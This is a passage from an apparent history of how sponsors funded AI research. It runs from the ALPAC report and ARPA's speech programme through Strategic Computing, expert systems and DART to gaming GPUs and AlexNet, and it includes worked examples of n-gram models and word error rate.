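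The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science and not judge it by its usefulness for translation. It also recommended practical work to make translation faster and cheaper, including glossaries and other aids for human translators. Pierce later suggested $2.5–3 million a year for the science, more than machine translation had received in an average year.

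Most people remembered only the verdict on translation. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding for translation research stopped for about twenty years. Some of the work had already ended, as Georgetown received nothing after 1963 and Harvard's project finished in 1964. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor, but he faults the committee for considering only the needs of American agencies and scientists, who wanted Russian translated into English. An exporter who had to supply manuals in six languages might have reached a different conclusion about the same machine. This criticism of the committee's economics is fair. A commercial sponsor in 1966 would still have received the same poor translations, though it might have kept a few more researchers employed until better methods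 arrived. It would also have had to earn much of its income abroad, because the committee put all spending on translation in the United States at roughly $22 million a year. An application can't fund much research toward general AI if the people it would replace cost so little.

### A thousand words of speech

In 1969 Pierce criticised speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He thought a general dictation machine would need intelligence and a knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. He also complained, more usefully, that researchers built elaborate systems, watched them fail in obscure ways and learned nothing definite, so that the work was "an experience, not an experiment". The linguist Mark Liberman says in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who did most to answer Pierce, that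 the letter did even more damage than ALPAC. Most American companies and academics left the field or retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker.

Lawrence Roberts started ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 against the advice of another National Academy committee. He wanted a system that could understand a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, talked him down to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The programme was to receive $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to extend it for five more. Bolt Beranek and Newman's early 1976 progress report, *Speech Understanding Systems*, gives the value of the company's two-year contract as $1,041,261,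 or about a sixth of the programme's budget for the period.

The contractors built quite different systems. Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay had separate modules for aspects of speech such as sounds, words and grammar. Each module posted hypotheses to a shared data store, called the "blackboard", and other modules could extend or reject them. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, used one large network containing every sentence its grammar allowed and the ways of pronouncing each. It searched this network for the path that best matched the recording. Bolt Beranek and Newman built HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". SRI and the System Development Corporation built a system together, but nobody tested it.

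Harpy came closest to the target in 1976 and may have exceeded it. According to the National Research Council, ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests when the programme began, and they disagreed about how to interpret the results. Some of those involved, including ARPA managers, believed the programme had failed.

A target of 1,000 words leaves open how many of them the machine must choose among at each step. If any word may follow any other, it must choose among all 1,000, but a restrictive grammar can cut the choice to 20 without reducing the vocabulary. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a system had done what ARPA asked. The agency cancelled the second five years and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

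### Jelinek and the counting of words

IBM kept going. Frederick Jelinek had joined the company in 1972 to work on dictation. His training was in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy lines, and he treated speech as such a message. The listener receives a sound A and wants the most likely words W, so the machine looks for the W that gives the largest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

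The second term measures how well the words fit the sound. The first measures how likely anyone is to say those words at all, and Jelinek's group estimated it with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few before it. A trigram model uses two:

P(port | leave the) = count("leave the port") / count("leave the")

Suppose "leave the" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed by "port" 30 times and by "fort" twice. A speaker mumbles the next word, and the sound fits "fort" slightly better, with a score of 0.6 against 0.4 for "port". The machine multiplies each score by the fraction of times that word follows "leave the", which gives 0.6 × 0.002 = 0.0012 for "fort" and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for "port". It chooses "port", whose result is ten times higher, without using any information about ships. The same kind of counting can choose between "cell" and "cage" in a biology article,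 if enough biology text has been collected.

Most linguists at the time thought this was a dead end. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally unlikely, because neither had ever occurred in English, even though only the first is grammatical. This is a good objection to a model that only counts word sequences, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion sequences of three, most of which will never appear in any collection of text. But researchers learned to estimate the likelihood of unseen sequences from more common, related ones, and Liberman cites later work showing that Chomsky's claim doesn't hold for statistical models in general.

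Jelinek's group then applied the method to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Canada had paid for the translations for its own purposes, and they gave the group the examples that Georgetown's rule writers had lacked. In 1989 IBM gave its aligned version of the text to other researchers.

Later language models still predict the next word, or piece of a word, from what came before. They replace the table of counts with a neural network, which can apply what it has learned about one word to similar words. Most now use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that can draw on far more than two preceding words.

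Industry paid for a good deal of this work. IBM, which had a profitable computer business, employed Jelinek until 1993 and supported statistical speech recognition through the years when ARPA had stopped funding the field. But ARPA had also funded some of the early work, including Dragon, a statistical recogniser that James Baker built as a student at Carnegie Mellon within the Speech Understanding Research programme. Harpy descended from Dragon. Public money returned in the mid-1980s, and IBM took part in the new programme. Calculating industry's share of the funding would require IBM's internal budgets. The dates alone suggest that industry probably paid for most of the American n-gram research between 1976 and 1984, and that the government paid for much of the shared data and testing that came afterwards.

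### How the common tests worked

The money for speech returned through Strategic Computing, a large DARPA programme of the 1980s. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the agency, started a new speech project and had to convince people who remembered both Pierce's letter and the quarrel of 1976. He adopted the practice of Jelinek's group, which compared methods on fixed data with a fixed score, and made it a contest between laboratories. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, describe the cycle that followed. In outline, a common task evaluation runs like this:

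1. The sponsor gives every team the same recordings, with correct transcripts, so that they can train and adjust their systems.
2. Everyone agrees on the score before the work starts, and a program calculates it.
3. A neutral body holds back another set of recordings until the systems are ready. In DARPA's case this was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A team that knew the test could prepare the answers in advance, much as Georgetown had written dictionary entries for its own sentences.
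4. The teams take the test, usually every year, and then meet at a workshop where each has to explain what it changed and how much difference the change made. The sponsor sets a new test, often a harder one, and they start again.

In the early tests, people read aloud on restricted subjects, and vocabularies grew from 1,000 words to 64,000. Good data was too expensive for most laboratories to collect alone. In 1992 DARPA paid to start the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania, on condition that it eventually support itself from membership and licence fees. Its catalogue now holds more than 900 collections of speech and text.

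The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the machine replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone says "the ship will leave the port at noon on Friday", which is ten words. One system writes "the ship will leave a port at noon Friday", replacing one word and dropping another, so its error rate is 20 percent. A second system writes "the ship will leave the fort at noon on Friday", and its error rate is 10 percent. The second system scores better, even though its one error would send a passenger to the wrong place and the first system's two errors would not.

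This way of scoring suited statistical methods. Suppose a system makes 2,000 errors on a 10,000-word test, a rate of 20 percent. If a linguist writes an excellent rule for a construction that occurs five times in the test, and the rule corrects an error each time, the rate falls only to 19.95 percent. If an engineer adds more text to the n-gram counts and corrects 60 errors scattered through the test, the rate falls to 19.4 percent. The engineer can show a sponsor more improvement, even though the linguist may have understood something important about English. When the next contest covers a new subject, the engineer can also redo the counts overnight, while the linguist has to write new rules.

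Small gains add up when every laboratory copies them. If thirty successive changes each remove 5 percent of the remaining errors, an error rate of 20 percent falls to about 4.3 percent. Liberman thinks speech recognition and translation became usable in roughly this way, through a very large number of small improvements without any major breakthrough.

### Dragon's many sponsors

James Baker and his wife Janet became interested in speech as students in New York in 1970, and moved to Carnegie Mellon because ARPA was paying for speech research there. While other researchers tried to give the machine knowledge of the speaker and the rules of English, the Bakers relied on the probability that certain words follow one another. Their approach soon began to outperform the others.

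In 1975 the Bakers joined IBM, where they built a program that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to process each sentence. IBM didn't seem in a hurry to sell anything simpler, so they left in 1979 for a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and supported it with custom projects, government research contracts and modest products that required the speaker to pause between words. DARPA gave the company the first of several contracts in 1986. The disk-drive maker Seagate later bought a quarter of the company, which paid for a larger staff. In July 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which transcribed ordinary continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released a rival the next month, and by the end of the year the two companies had sold more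 than 75,000 copies.

Consumers started paying for continuous dictation about 27 years after the Bakers began. It's hard to see how more money from any of their sponsors could have brought that date forward by a decade, because the work depended on faster computers. A program that needs an hour to process a five-second sentence is 720 times too slow, and computers that double in speed every two years need about 19 years to close that gap. Counting from the late 1970s, that gives the late 1990s. The estimate fits the actual date partly by luck, because Dragon's program had also improved and ran on a much cheaper kind of machine. But the Bakers themselves began building the product after realising in 1993 that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and their various sponsors had kept the work going until then.

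### Did the tests narrow the research?

Many researchers disliked the contests at first and complained that constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. A more serious objection came from the National Research Council, which said the contests may have reduced the range of methods tried, because every participant quickly adopted whatever had won. Some critics also saw the contests as a sign that DARPA was losing interest in basic research. The goal was also narrower than in 1971, when ARPA asked for machines that understood speech well enough to avoid errors of meaning. The tests of the late 1980s began with transcription, which a program could score.

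Liberman replies that the tests made it hard to mislead a sponsor. ARPA had spent about $15 million on speech by 1976 and could not agree with its own contractors about whether they had succeeded. After 1986 it could see the error rate fall from year to year, which justified steady support for decades even though no product had yet found a mass market. Newcomers could join without belonging to a famous laboratory, and some groups took part without any DARPA money.

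That is a convincing answer to Pierce, but only a partial answer to the charge of narrowing. A contest shows which of the methods entered is best at the task, but not what a neglected method would have achieved with ten years of support. The statistical approach itself survived its early years at IBM and Carnegie Mellon before there were any contests to win. However, the tests didn't lock researchers into that approach. When neural networks began to make fewer errors, around 2010, speech researchers switched to them within a few years because they already trusted the score.

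Sponsors also continued to choose the task, where their influence is easier to see. American agencies wanted to know what foreigners were saying, so much of the translation research they paid for was into English. Microsoft's researchers worked on translation from English into other languages because the company wanted to sell its products abroad.

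## Strategic Computing and expert systems, 1980–1993

In the early 1980s AI researchers gained two generous sponsors. Companies began to buy expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists, and in 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of $1 billion. The fullest account of the programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support, and it never gave Roland and Shiman all the records they asked for.

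### Japan's Fifth Generation

Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. Given "this ship needs a crane to unload" and "only Yokohama has a crane", it would infer that the ship must unload at Yokohama. The engineers planned to run huge numbers of these inferences at once on parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors.

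Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind DENDRAL, publicised the Japanese threat in a 1983 book named after the project. He was also turning his research into businesses, and DARPA later paid two companies he had helped to found. He stood to gain if Congress believed his warning, though he may have been sincere.

The Japanese project ended in 1992 after ten years and roughly $400 million in spending. Its engineers had built working parallel machines, but ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that hardly anyone wanted the specialized ones, and the ministry gave the software away. Roland and Shiman credit the project with improving Japan's computing infrastructure, but they conclude that the American lead in AI and software grew during the same decade. Even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought Japan had been on the wrong track before the United States responded.

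### Three applications to pull the rest

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve chips, parallel computers and AI software in general, and find uses for them as they matured. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted he could sell such a vague plan in Washington. According to the Good Science Project, Cooper built the pitch around three military applications: a driverless land vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the navy. Kahn thought it unwise to promise particular machines when nobody could predict how the research would go, but he eventually gave way.

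The choice of applications was somewhat haphazard. Kahn first suggested a robot submarine, but the navy was already doing similar research in secret. Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, wanted a vehicle with legs, which a colleague remembered as his "crazy walking war machine", but they settled on one with wheels.

Cooper expected the applications both to win over Congress and to advance the general research, because they had deadlines and required abilities that computers didn't yet have. The vehicle needed vision, the pilot's assistant had to understand speech in a noisy cockpit, and all three applications needed expert systems much larger than any in existence. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. The Apollo programme had drawn mainly on established science, as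 the National Research Council points out, whereas Strategic Computing depended on advances that researchers had yet to make.

DARPA also relied less on its favoured university laboratories. About 60 percent of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

### The land vehicle

In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build the driverless vehicle, the agency's first major mobile robot since Shakey. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. Martin built a box ten feet high on eight wheels, with a video camera at the front.

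The software looked for the edges of the road in each picture, calculated the points midway between them, plotted those points in three dimensions and steered along them. This took so long that the vehicle was always driving partly on a guess about what lay ahead. Roland and Shiman describe several public demonstrations, including these:

| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow a fairly straight paved road for 1 km, at least 75 percent of it by sight | 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 86 percent by sight |
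| November 1985 | Drive at up to 10 km/h, take a sharp bend, stop at a junction, turn round and come back | Passed |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered round plastic bins at up to 8 km/h |

The first run was slower than most people walk, but DARPA said it was a hundred times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle also became the first autonomous vehicle to cross open country on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and steep slopes.

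Finding the road was much harder than Martin or DARPA had expected. Software that worked one month failed the next because the light had changed. In autumn the low sun reflected off polished pebbles in the tarmac, and heavy vehicles left dirt that the software misidentified as the edge of the road. Maryland's first program sometimes calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. The second worked only on flat ground, and the third could handle hills but not bends. The fourth handled bends too, but it ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

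Martin had little time to look for a more general solution. Late in 1984 DARPA added the May 1985 demonstration, six months ahead of the first one planned, perhaps to have something to show during the congressional budget hearings. It later added a yearly preview. Martin couldn't risk failing in public, so it bought most of its components off the shelf and wrote software for the next test. One subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that it worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a car park. Martin ran more than 400 tests in two months before one demonstration, and university researchers who wanted to try something risky on the vehicle rarely got the chance.

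DARPA also hindered Cooper's plan by hiring the vision researchers last. Several of them, whose results were supposed to be used in the vehicle, still had no contract when it made its first public run. Martin's computers also used a different operating system from the universities' and had no connection to the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

A panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project in Denver on 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle's successful demonstration. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle for researchers to share, but few of them wanted to use it, and it would have cost $3–4 million a year. The army, its supposed customer, had shown little interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge,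 slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle helps to separate the effect of the demonstrations from the difficulty of the problem. The university had persuaded DARPA to pay for Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van that carried computers and graduate students, with no requirement for press demonstrations. In early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second. By 1991 its builders had concluded that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, as Martin had found under more pressure. DARPA had estimated in 1983 that an autonomous vehicle would need between 10 and 100 billion computer instructions a second, at least 250 times the 30 to 40 million that existing machines managed. Ordinary computers that doubled in speed every two years would take about 16 years to close that gap.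 The demonstrations wasted researchers' time, but a more patient sponsor would probably not have had a dependable driverless vehicle in 1988 either.

### Pilots and admirals

Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led rival teams on the Pilot's Associate. They paid half the cost because they thought the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter. In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve and revised the mission plan, although it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, according to the Good Science Project. DARPA then told the air force to make the system ready for an existing aircraft as soon as possible. The engineers chose safer technology to meet that demand, and in 1992 they demonstrated the system, which was officially an "unqualified success". Carl Lizza, an air force scientist who worked on it, considered it a failure, and no such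 system was in service by the end of the decade.

The navy got software it could use. DARPA's contractors installed it in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where it received the same data as the real command centre, and naval officers told the developers what to fix. By 1987, the first of five planned expert systems took 90 minutes to do work on ship readiness that took the staff 15 hours. The task suited the AI that existed because reports about ships already came as words and numbers, and the system didn't have to interpret a landscape or keep up with a jet.

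Strategic Computing helps show why some capabilities come before others, because one sponsor paid for several of them in the same years and for the same applications. Roland and Shiman judge that speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, while vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. This supports the view that technical difficulty matters more than what a sponsor wants. The comparison is imperfect because speech researchers also had annual tests with an agreed score, and nobody had an equally good score for a general expert system.

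### What the government spent

The three applications did help DARPA to pay for more general research, because Congress funded the promise of them long before anybody knew whether they would work. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI with and without Strategic Computing, and the difference between the two gives the programme's share:

| Federal AI spending ($ million) | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
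|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 81.5 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 54.5 | 73 |
| Strategic Computing | 49 | 116 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 252 | 274 |
| Applied share, including Strategic Computing | 58% | 68% | 69% |

Spending on basic research almost doubled, so the growing applied share does not show that weapons projects took money away from it. Strategic Computing was not the only reason for the shift, since the applied share rose even more steeply excluding the program, from 22 percent to 46 percent.

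The totals also exaggerate how much the government spent on AI. The $116 million for 1986 matches Roland and Shiman's figure for the entire programme after that year's budget cuts, including its microchips and parallel computers. DARPA's computing office spent only $19.8 million of its Strategic Computing money on AI research that year, not counting the three applications.

### XCON and the price of a rule

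Companies had started paying for expert systems before Strategic Computing began. The best-known customer was Digital Equipment Corporation, which assembled computers to order from a long list of parts. An order could easily leave out a cable or include more boards than the cabinet would hold. In 1980 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version of XCON, a program that checked orders and added missing parts.

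An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and the inference engine decides which rule to apply next. A simplified rule for configuring a computer might be:

if the order contains a disk drive, and no cabinet has room for it, then add a cabinet

The engine looks for a rule whose conditions fit the order, makes the change and looks again. The new cabinet may need its own power supply, so a second rule adds one, and a third adds the cable that connects it. When no more rules apply, the order is complete.

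By the mid-1980s, the computer manufacturer that used XCON estimated that the system saved it $40 million a year, nearly as much as the whole federal government spent on basic AI research in 1984. The company was judging its own success, but even half that amount would have been impressive. However, it had no particular reason to spend the savings on general AI. An application can be very valuable without funding much research if the customer keeps most of the value.

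Other companies wanted their own expert systems. PROSPECTOR, an expert system that held the knowledge of nine geologists, reportedly helped a mining company find molybdenum in Washington State. Start-ups offered students salaries of $30,000 to leave graduate school.

Expert systems were also brittle. They failed abruptly when a case fell slightly outside their rules. An engineer given an unfamiliar disk drive can read the manual, notice that the drive is unusually heavy and put it at the bottom of the cabinet, but a program with no rule about weight will put it anywhere that has space. A small change in the product could also make existing rules wrong. If a manufacturer sells 400 components, there are 79,800 possible pairs of them. Adding one component creates 400 more pairs, and someone has to identify the minority that interfere with each other.

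Rules for expert systems took a lot of work to write. MYCIN, a medical system that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, took 20 person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person-year. At that rate, DARPA's 30,000-rule system would have taken more than 1,200 person-years.

Expert systems nevertheless remained in use. A survey cited by the National Research Council put the North American market at about $250 million in the late 1990s, with more than 12,000 systems in operation. But customers had bought tools for particular jobs, and a program's ability to configure computers didn't help it diagnose infections.

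### A general tool, and machines to run it

DARPA hoped to reduce the labour with a general-purpose expert system. A programmer would take the finished inference engine and load the knowledge for a new subject. The agency chose two Californian start-ups to develop it, both with close links to Feigenbaum. Teknowledge received an initial $1.8 million, and IntelliCorp, which had recently been selling genetics software, received $1.3 million.

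Neither company produced the general tool. Teknowledge's system, ABE, was late and couldn't do everything the company had promised, although the navy used it in a prototype for comparing campaign plans. ABE also suffered because its sponsors wanted different things. Teknowledge had written it in Lisp, which AI researchers preferred, but General Motors, a large investor in the company, wanted its expert systems in C, which ordinary business computers could run. DARPA's second contract didn't let Teknowledge spend the money on a translation, so the company eventually paid for one itself.

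Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, argued that expert systems worked because programmers had cleverly adapted them to narrow subjects, and that nobody had found a general principle behind them. He compared the quest for AI to rowing to the Moon, which no number of galley slaves could do. He cut the budget for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. His argument fits what had happened at Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, though two young companies with inexperienced managers weren't a strong test of it.

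The boom had also created a market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp quickly. DARPA bought them for researchers and helped Texas Instruments develop a Lisp processor on a single chip. Then general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, became fast enough to do the same work, and they cost much less. If special hardware runs a program four times as fast as an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years, the advantage lasts four years unless the makers of the special hardware improve it too. Makers of ordinary computers could spread the cost of improvement over far more customers. The Lisp machine market collapsed in the late 1980s, around the time companies were growing doubtful about expert systems.

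### Cyc

Douglas Lenat believed that expert systems were brittle, failing outside their subjects, because they lacked the ordinary knowledge that every human expert has. A loan-approval program, for example, might accept a nineteen-year-old who claims to have held the same job for twenty years, because it has no rule that a person's years in a job can't exceed their age. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down such common sense by hand, which he thought would fix the problem.

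The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas research consortium that American companies had set up largely in response to Japan, sponsored Lenat's work on Cyc. Its members supported the project for about ten years, which was unusually long for industry. Lenat's staff entered statements in a formal language based on logic, including many too obvious for anyone to normally say, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. The inference engine could then combine them. In the mid-1990s Lenat moved the project to a new company, Cycorp, which relied on contracts from businesses and government agencies, including DARPA.

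Cyc was an explicit attempt at an important part of general AI, and its main aim stayed the same when its sponsor changed. Lenat hoped that after about a decade it would know enough to read ordinary text and learn most of the rest on its own. Cycorp eventually accumulated millions of statements, and its customers found uses for them, but people still had to do much of the teaching. Much later, language models acquired a good deal of common sense by training on text from the web. Lenat had steady support for his approach, so lack of money is not a good explanation for why Cyc didn't do this first. A larger budget would have paid for more statements, and perhaps a somewhat better engine, but it isn't clear that either would have enabled the system to read.

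### Did DART repay everything?

DARPA funded DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which helped military planners to move troops and equipment during the Gulf War of 1990–91. A planner could use DART to check whether the available transport could carry out a plan, change the plan and check again. For example, if a plan called for 90,000 tons of equipment to arrive in 30 days but the ships could carry only 2,000 tons a day, 30,000 tons would be late. The planner could then try another port or send less urgent cargo later.

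Hedberg (2002) reports in *DART* that a team led by the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman compressed an 18-month project into ten weeks and installed the system about halfway through the six-month build-up to the war. Work continued after the fighting, and Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) described what the system did in a December report for DARPA, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*.

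According to Hedberg, Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, said that DART had paid back 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within a few months. The National Research Council traces the claim to *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (1994), a research agenda proposed to the agency by AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers. The Council says that AAAI was paraphrasing a former director, presumably Reis. The claim has changed in the retelling. Roland and Shiman mention a version that covers only the AI spending within Strategic Computing, while another includes AI research by the whole United States government.

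All this rests on Reis's opinion of his own agency's work. The Council repeats it without giving figures for what DART saved or what DARPA had spent, and nobody seems to have published the calculation, if there was one. It is therefore impossible to say whether Reis was counting cheaper transport, staff time, a faster deployment or the value of having the system in a war.

The federal figures give some idea of how large the savings would have had to be. DARPA spent about $735 million on AI from 1984 to 1988 counting all of Strategic Computing, or about $300 million counting none of it. These were only five of the 30 years, though probably the most expensive ones. If the transport that DART helped to plan cost $5 billion, the program would have had to cut that bill by 6 percent to repay even the $300 million. DART also arrived when half of the build-up was over. Savings of that size are conceivable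 in such a large operation. But DART also contained databases and ordinary software, and planners would have found some of the same improvements without it, so not all of the saving would be due to AI research.

DART was useful, and some of its methods came from research that ARPA had supported for decades without a definite use in mind. One was automated planning, which the robot Shakey had used to push boxes around a few rooms. This is a reasonable argument for open-ended funding, even if the famous claim that DART repaid ARPA's investment in AI is wrong.

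### Neural networks and what remained

By the Gulf War, DARPA had begun to support a different kind of AI, neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, a way of training neural networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the network's answer to calculate how much each weight contributed, so that a program can adjust all of them. In 1987 DARPA commissioned MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to study whether neural networks deserved military funding, and followed the study with a programme that compared them with established methods on problems such as sonar and radar.

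These problems suited networks much better than expert systems. An experienced sonar operator may be able to tell a submarine from a whale by its sound without being able to explain how, so it is hard to write rules for the task. A network needs only recordings labelled with the right answers, and the navy had good reasons to collect those. Schwartz also started a small programme on neural models while cutting the rest of DARPA's AI research. He reduced the computing office's spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

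Strategic Computing gradually ended in the early 1990s. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988 and shifted its attention to high-performance computing, where progress was easier to show. Congress never asked DARPA to account for the intelligent machines the program had set out to build.

The programme left behind many trained computer scientists. By the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had helped to produce 100 doctorates and 120 master's degrees in computer science. The programme had also paid for a service that made experimental chips for universities, and for much of the improvement in speech recognition. Its parallel computers look like ancestors of the machines that train AI today, but they were very hard to program, and their best-known maker, Thinking Machines, stopped building hardware long before researchers turned to graphics chips.

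Work on Navlab continued after work on the army's vehicle ended. Carnegie Mellon used further money from DARPA to build a second version on a military truck in the early 1990s. Dean Pomerleau, a student there, had trained a small neural network to steer using examples of a person driving, so nobody had to write rules for recognizing the edge of a road. The new vehicle used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had given little attention, and reached 62 miles an hour on the highway.

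## AI research paid for by games, advertising and trading, 2006–2025

Lisp machines failed largely because the makers of ordinary computers could spread their costs over far more customers. Neural networks later benefited from the same economics, because the chips that suited them best already had millions of buyers who wanted them for video games. Advertising then paid for much of the research, and share trading paid for DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, though none of the three businesses needed general AI.

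### Why a games card can train a neural network

A game stores the corners of every wall and figure as coordinates, and recalculates them whenever the player moves. To rotate a flat shape, for example, it replaces each corner (x, y) with a new one:

x′ = a × x + b × y

y′ = c × x + d × y

The numbers a, b, c and d depend on the angle. A neural network layer with two inputs and two neurons does the same calculation, but x and y might be the brightness of two pixels, and a, b, c and d are weights. The network then applies a simple step to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which takes more multiplications of the same kind.

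Each corner's new position can be calculated independently of the others, so a chip can work on thousands of them at once. The same is true of the neurons in a layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons needs a million multiplications for each image, and they can happen in any order. An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, but it fetches numbers from memory through a channel with limited capacity. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that training a network with many layers quickly used up that capacity. A graphics chip has hundreds of simple processors working in parallel.

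Engineers had been designing special chips for neural networks since the late 1980s, but they had too few customers. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million, over two or three years. Development alone would add $30,000–80,000 to the price of each chip if 1,000 laboratories bought one each, but only $3–8 if ten million game players did.

At first, researchers who wanted to use a graphics card for their calculations had to set them up as image processing, storing numbers as the colours of pixels. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let people program its cards for other purposes in a version of the programming language C. Nvidia built the necessary circuits into the cards it sold to gamers, who therefore helped pay for them, though most had no use for them. The company hoped to attract scientists and engineers, such as those simulating molecules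 or searching for oil. Hooker calls the arrival of graphics chips in neural network research a "hardware fluke". That seems right about the chips, but Nvidia had spent years and a good deal of money making them usable for something other than games.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest, which compared image recognition programs on the same task. Each team trained its program on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from leopards to container ships. The program then made up to five guesses about each test photograph, and it scored an error if none was right.

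The Toronto network, AlexNet, had 60 million weights and didn't fit into the memory of one graphics card, so Krizhevsky split it between two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each, and trained it for five or six days. The team's entry had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The entry combined the predictions of several networks, but even a single network had an error rate of only about 18 percent.

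Game players had paid for only part of this work. Canadian public money had supported Hinton's research while neural networks were unpopular, and the photographs came from people who had posted them online. But no Canadian research council could have paid to develop successive generations of better chips.

The cards also made it affordable for universities to take part. In the same year, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker notes that another team did the same task a year later with two cores and four graphics chips.

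### Does hardware choose the ideas?

Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers need a working demonstration to persuade others, and they can only demonstrate what their machines run well. An idea that arrives before suitable hardware exists looks like a failure, as deep neural networks did for more than twenty years. Symbolic AI had Lisp, a language that suited it, and Hooker says most of the special parallel computers of the 1980s also favoured logic programs.

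One of Hooker's more recent examples is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that other neural networks use. This shows that the chips make some ideas slow to test, though not that capsule networks would have outperformed other designs on better hardware. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how well a neglected idea would have done.

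Her argument is about methods, but a method can also affect which abilities come first. Neural networks were especially good at perception, which symbolic programs had always done badly. Computers could prove theorems in 1956 but couldn't reliably name the animal in a photograph until after 2012. Cheap graphics chips probably shortened that gap by years. People who bought graphics cards for games helped pay for this progress, though hardly any of them wanted a machine that could recognise images.

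*First Tragedy, then Parse*, a 2023 essay, counters that researchers can influence hardware too. It recommends developing algorithms for chips that aren't yet widely available, which would help create a market for them. This advice would have been hard to follow in 2012, because AI researchers bought too few chips for Nvidia to design around their needs. Even in the financial year ending in January 2016, games brought in about 56 percent of Nvidia's revenue and data centres about 7 percent.

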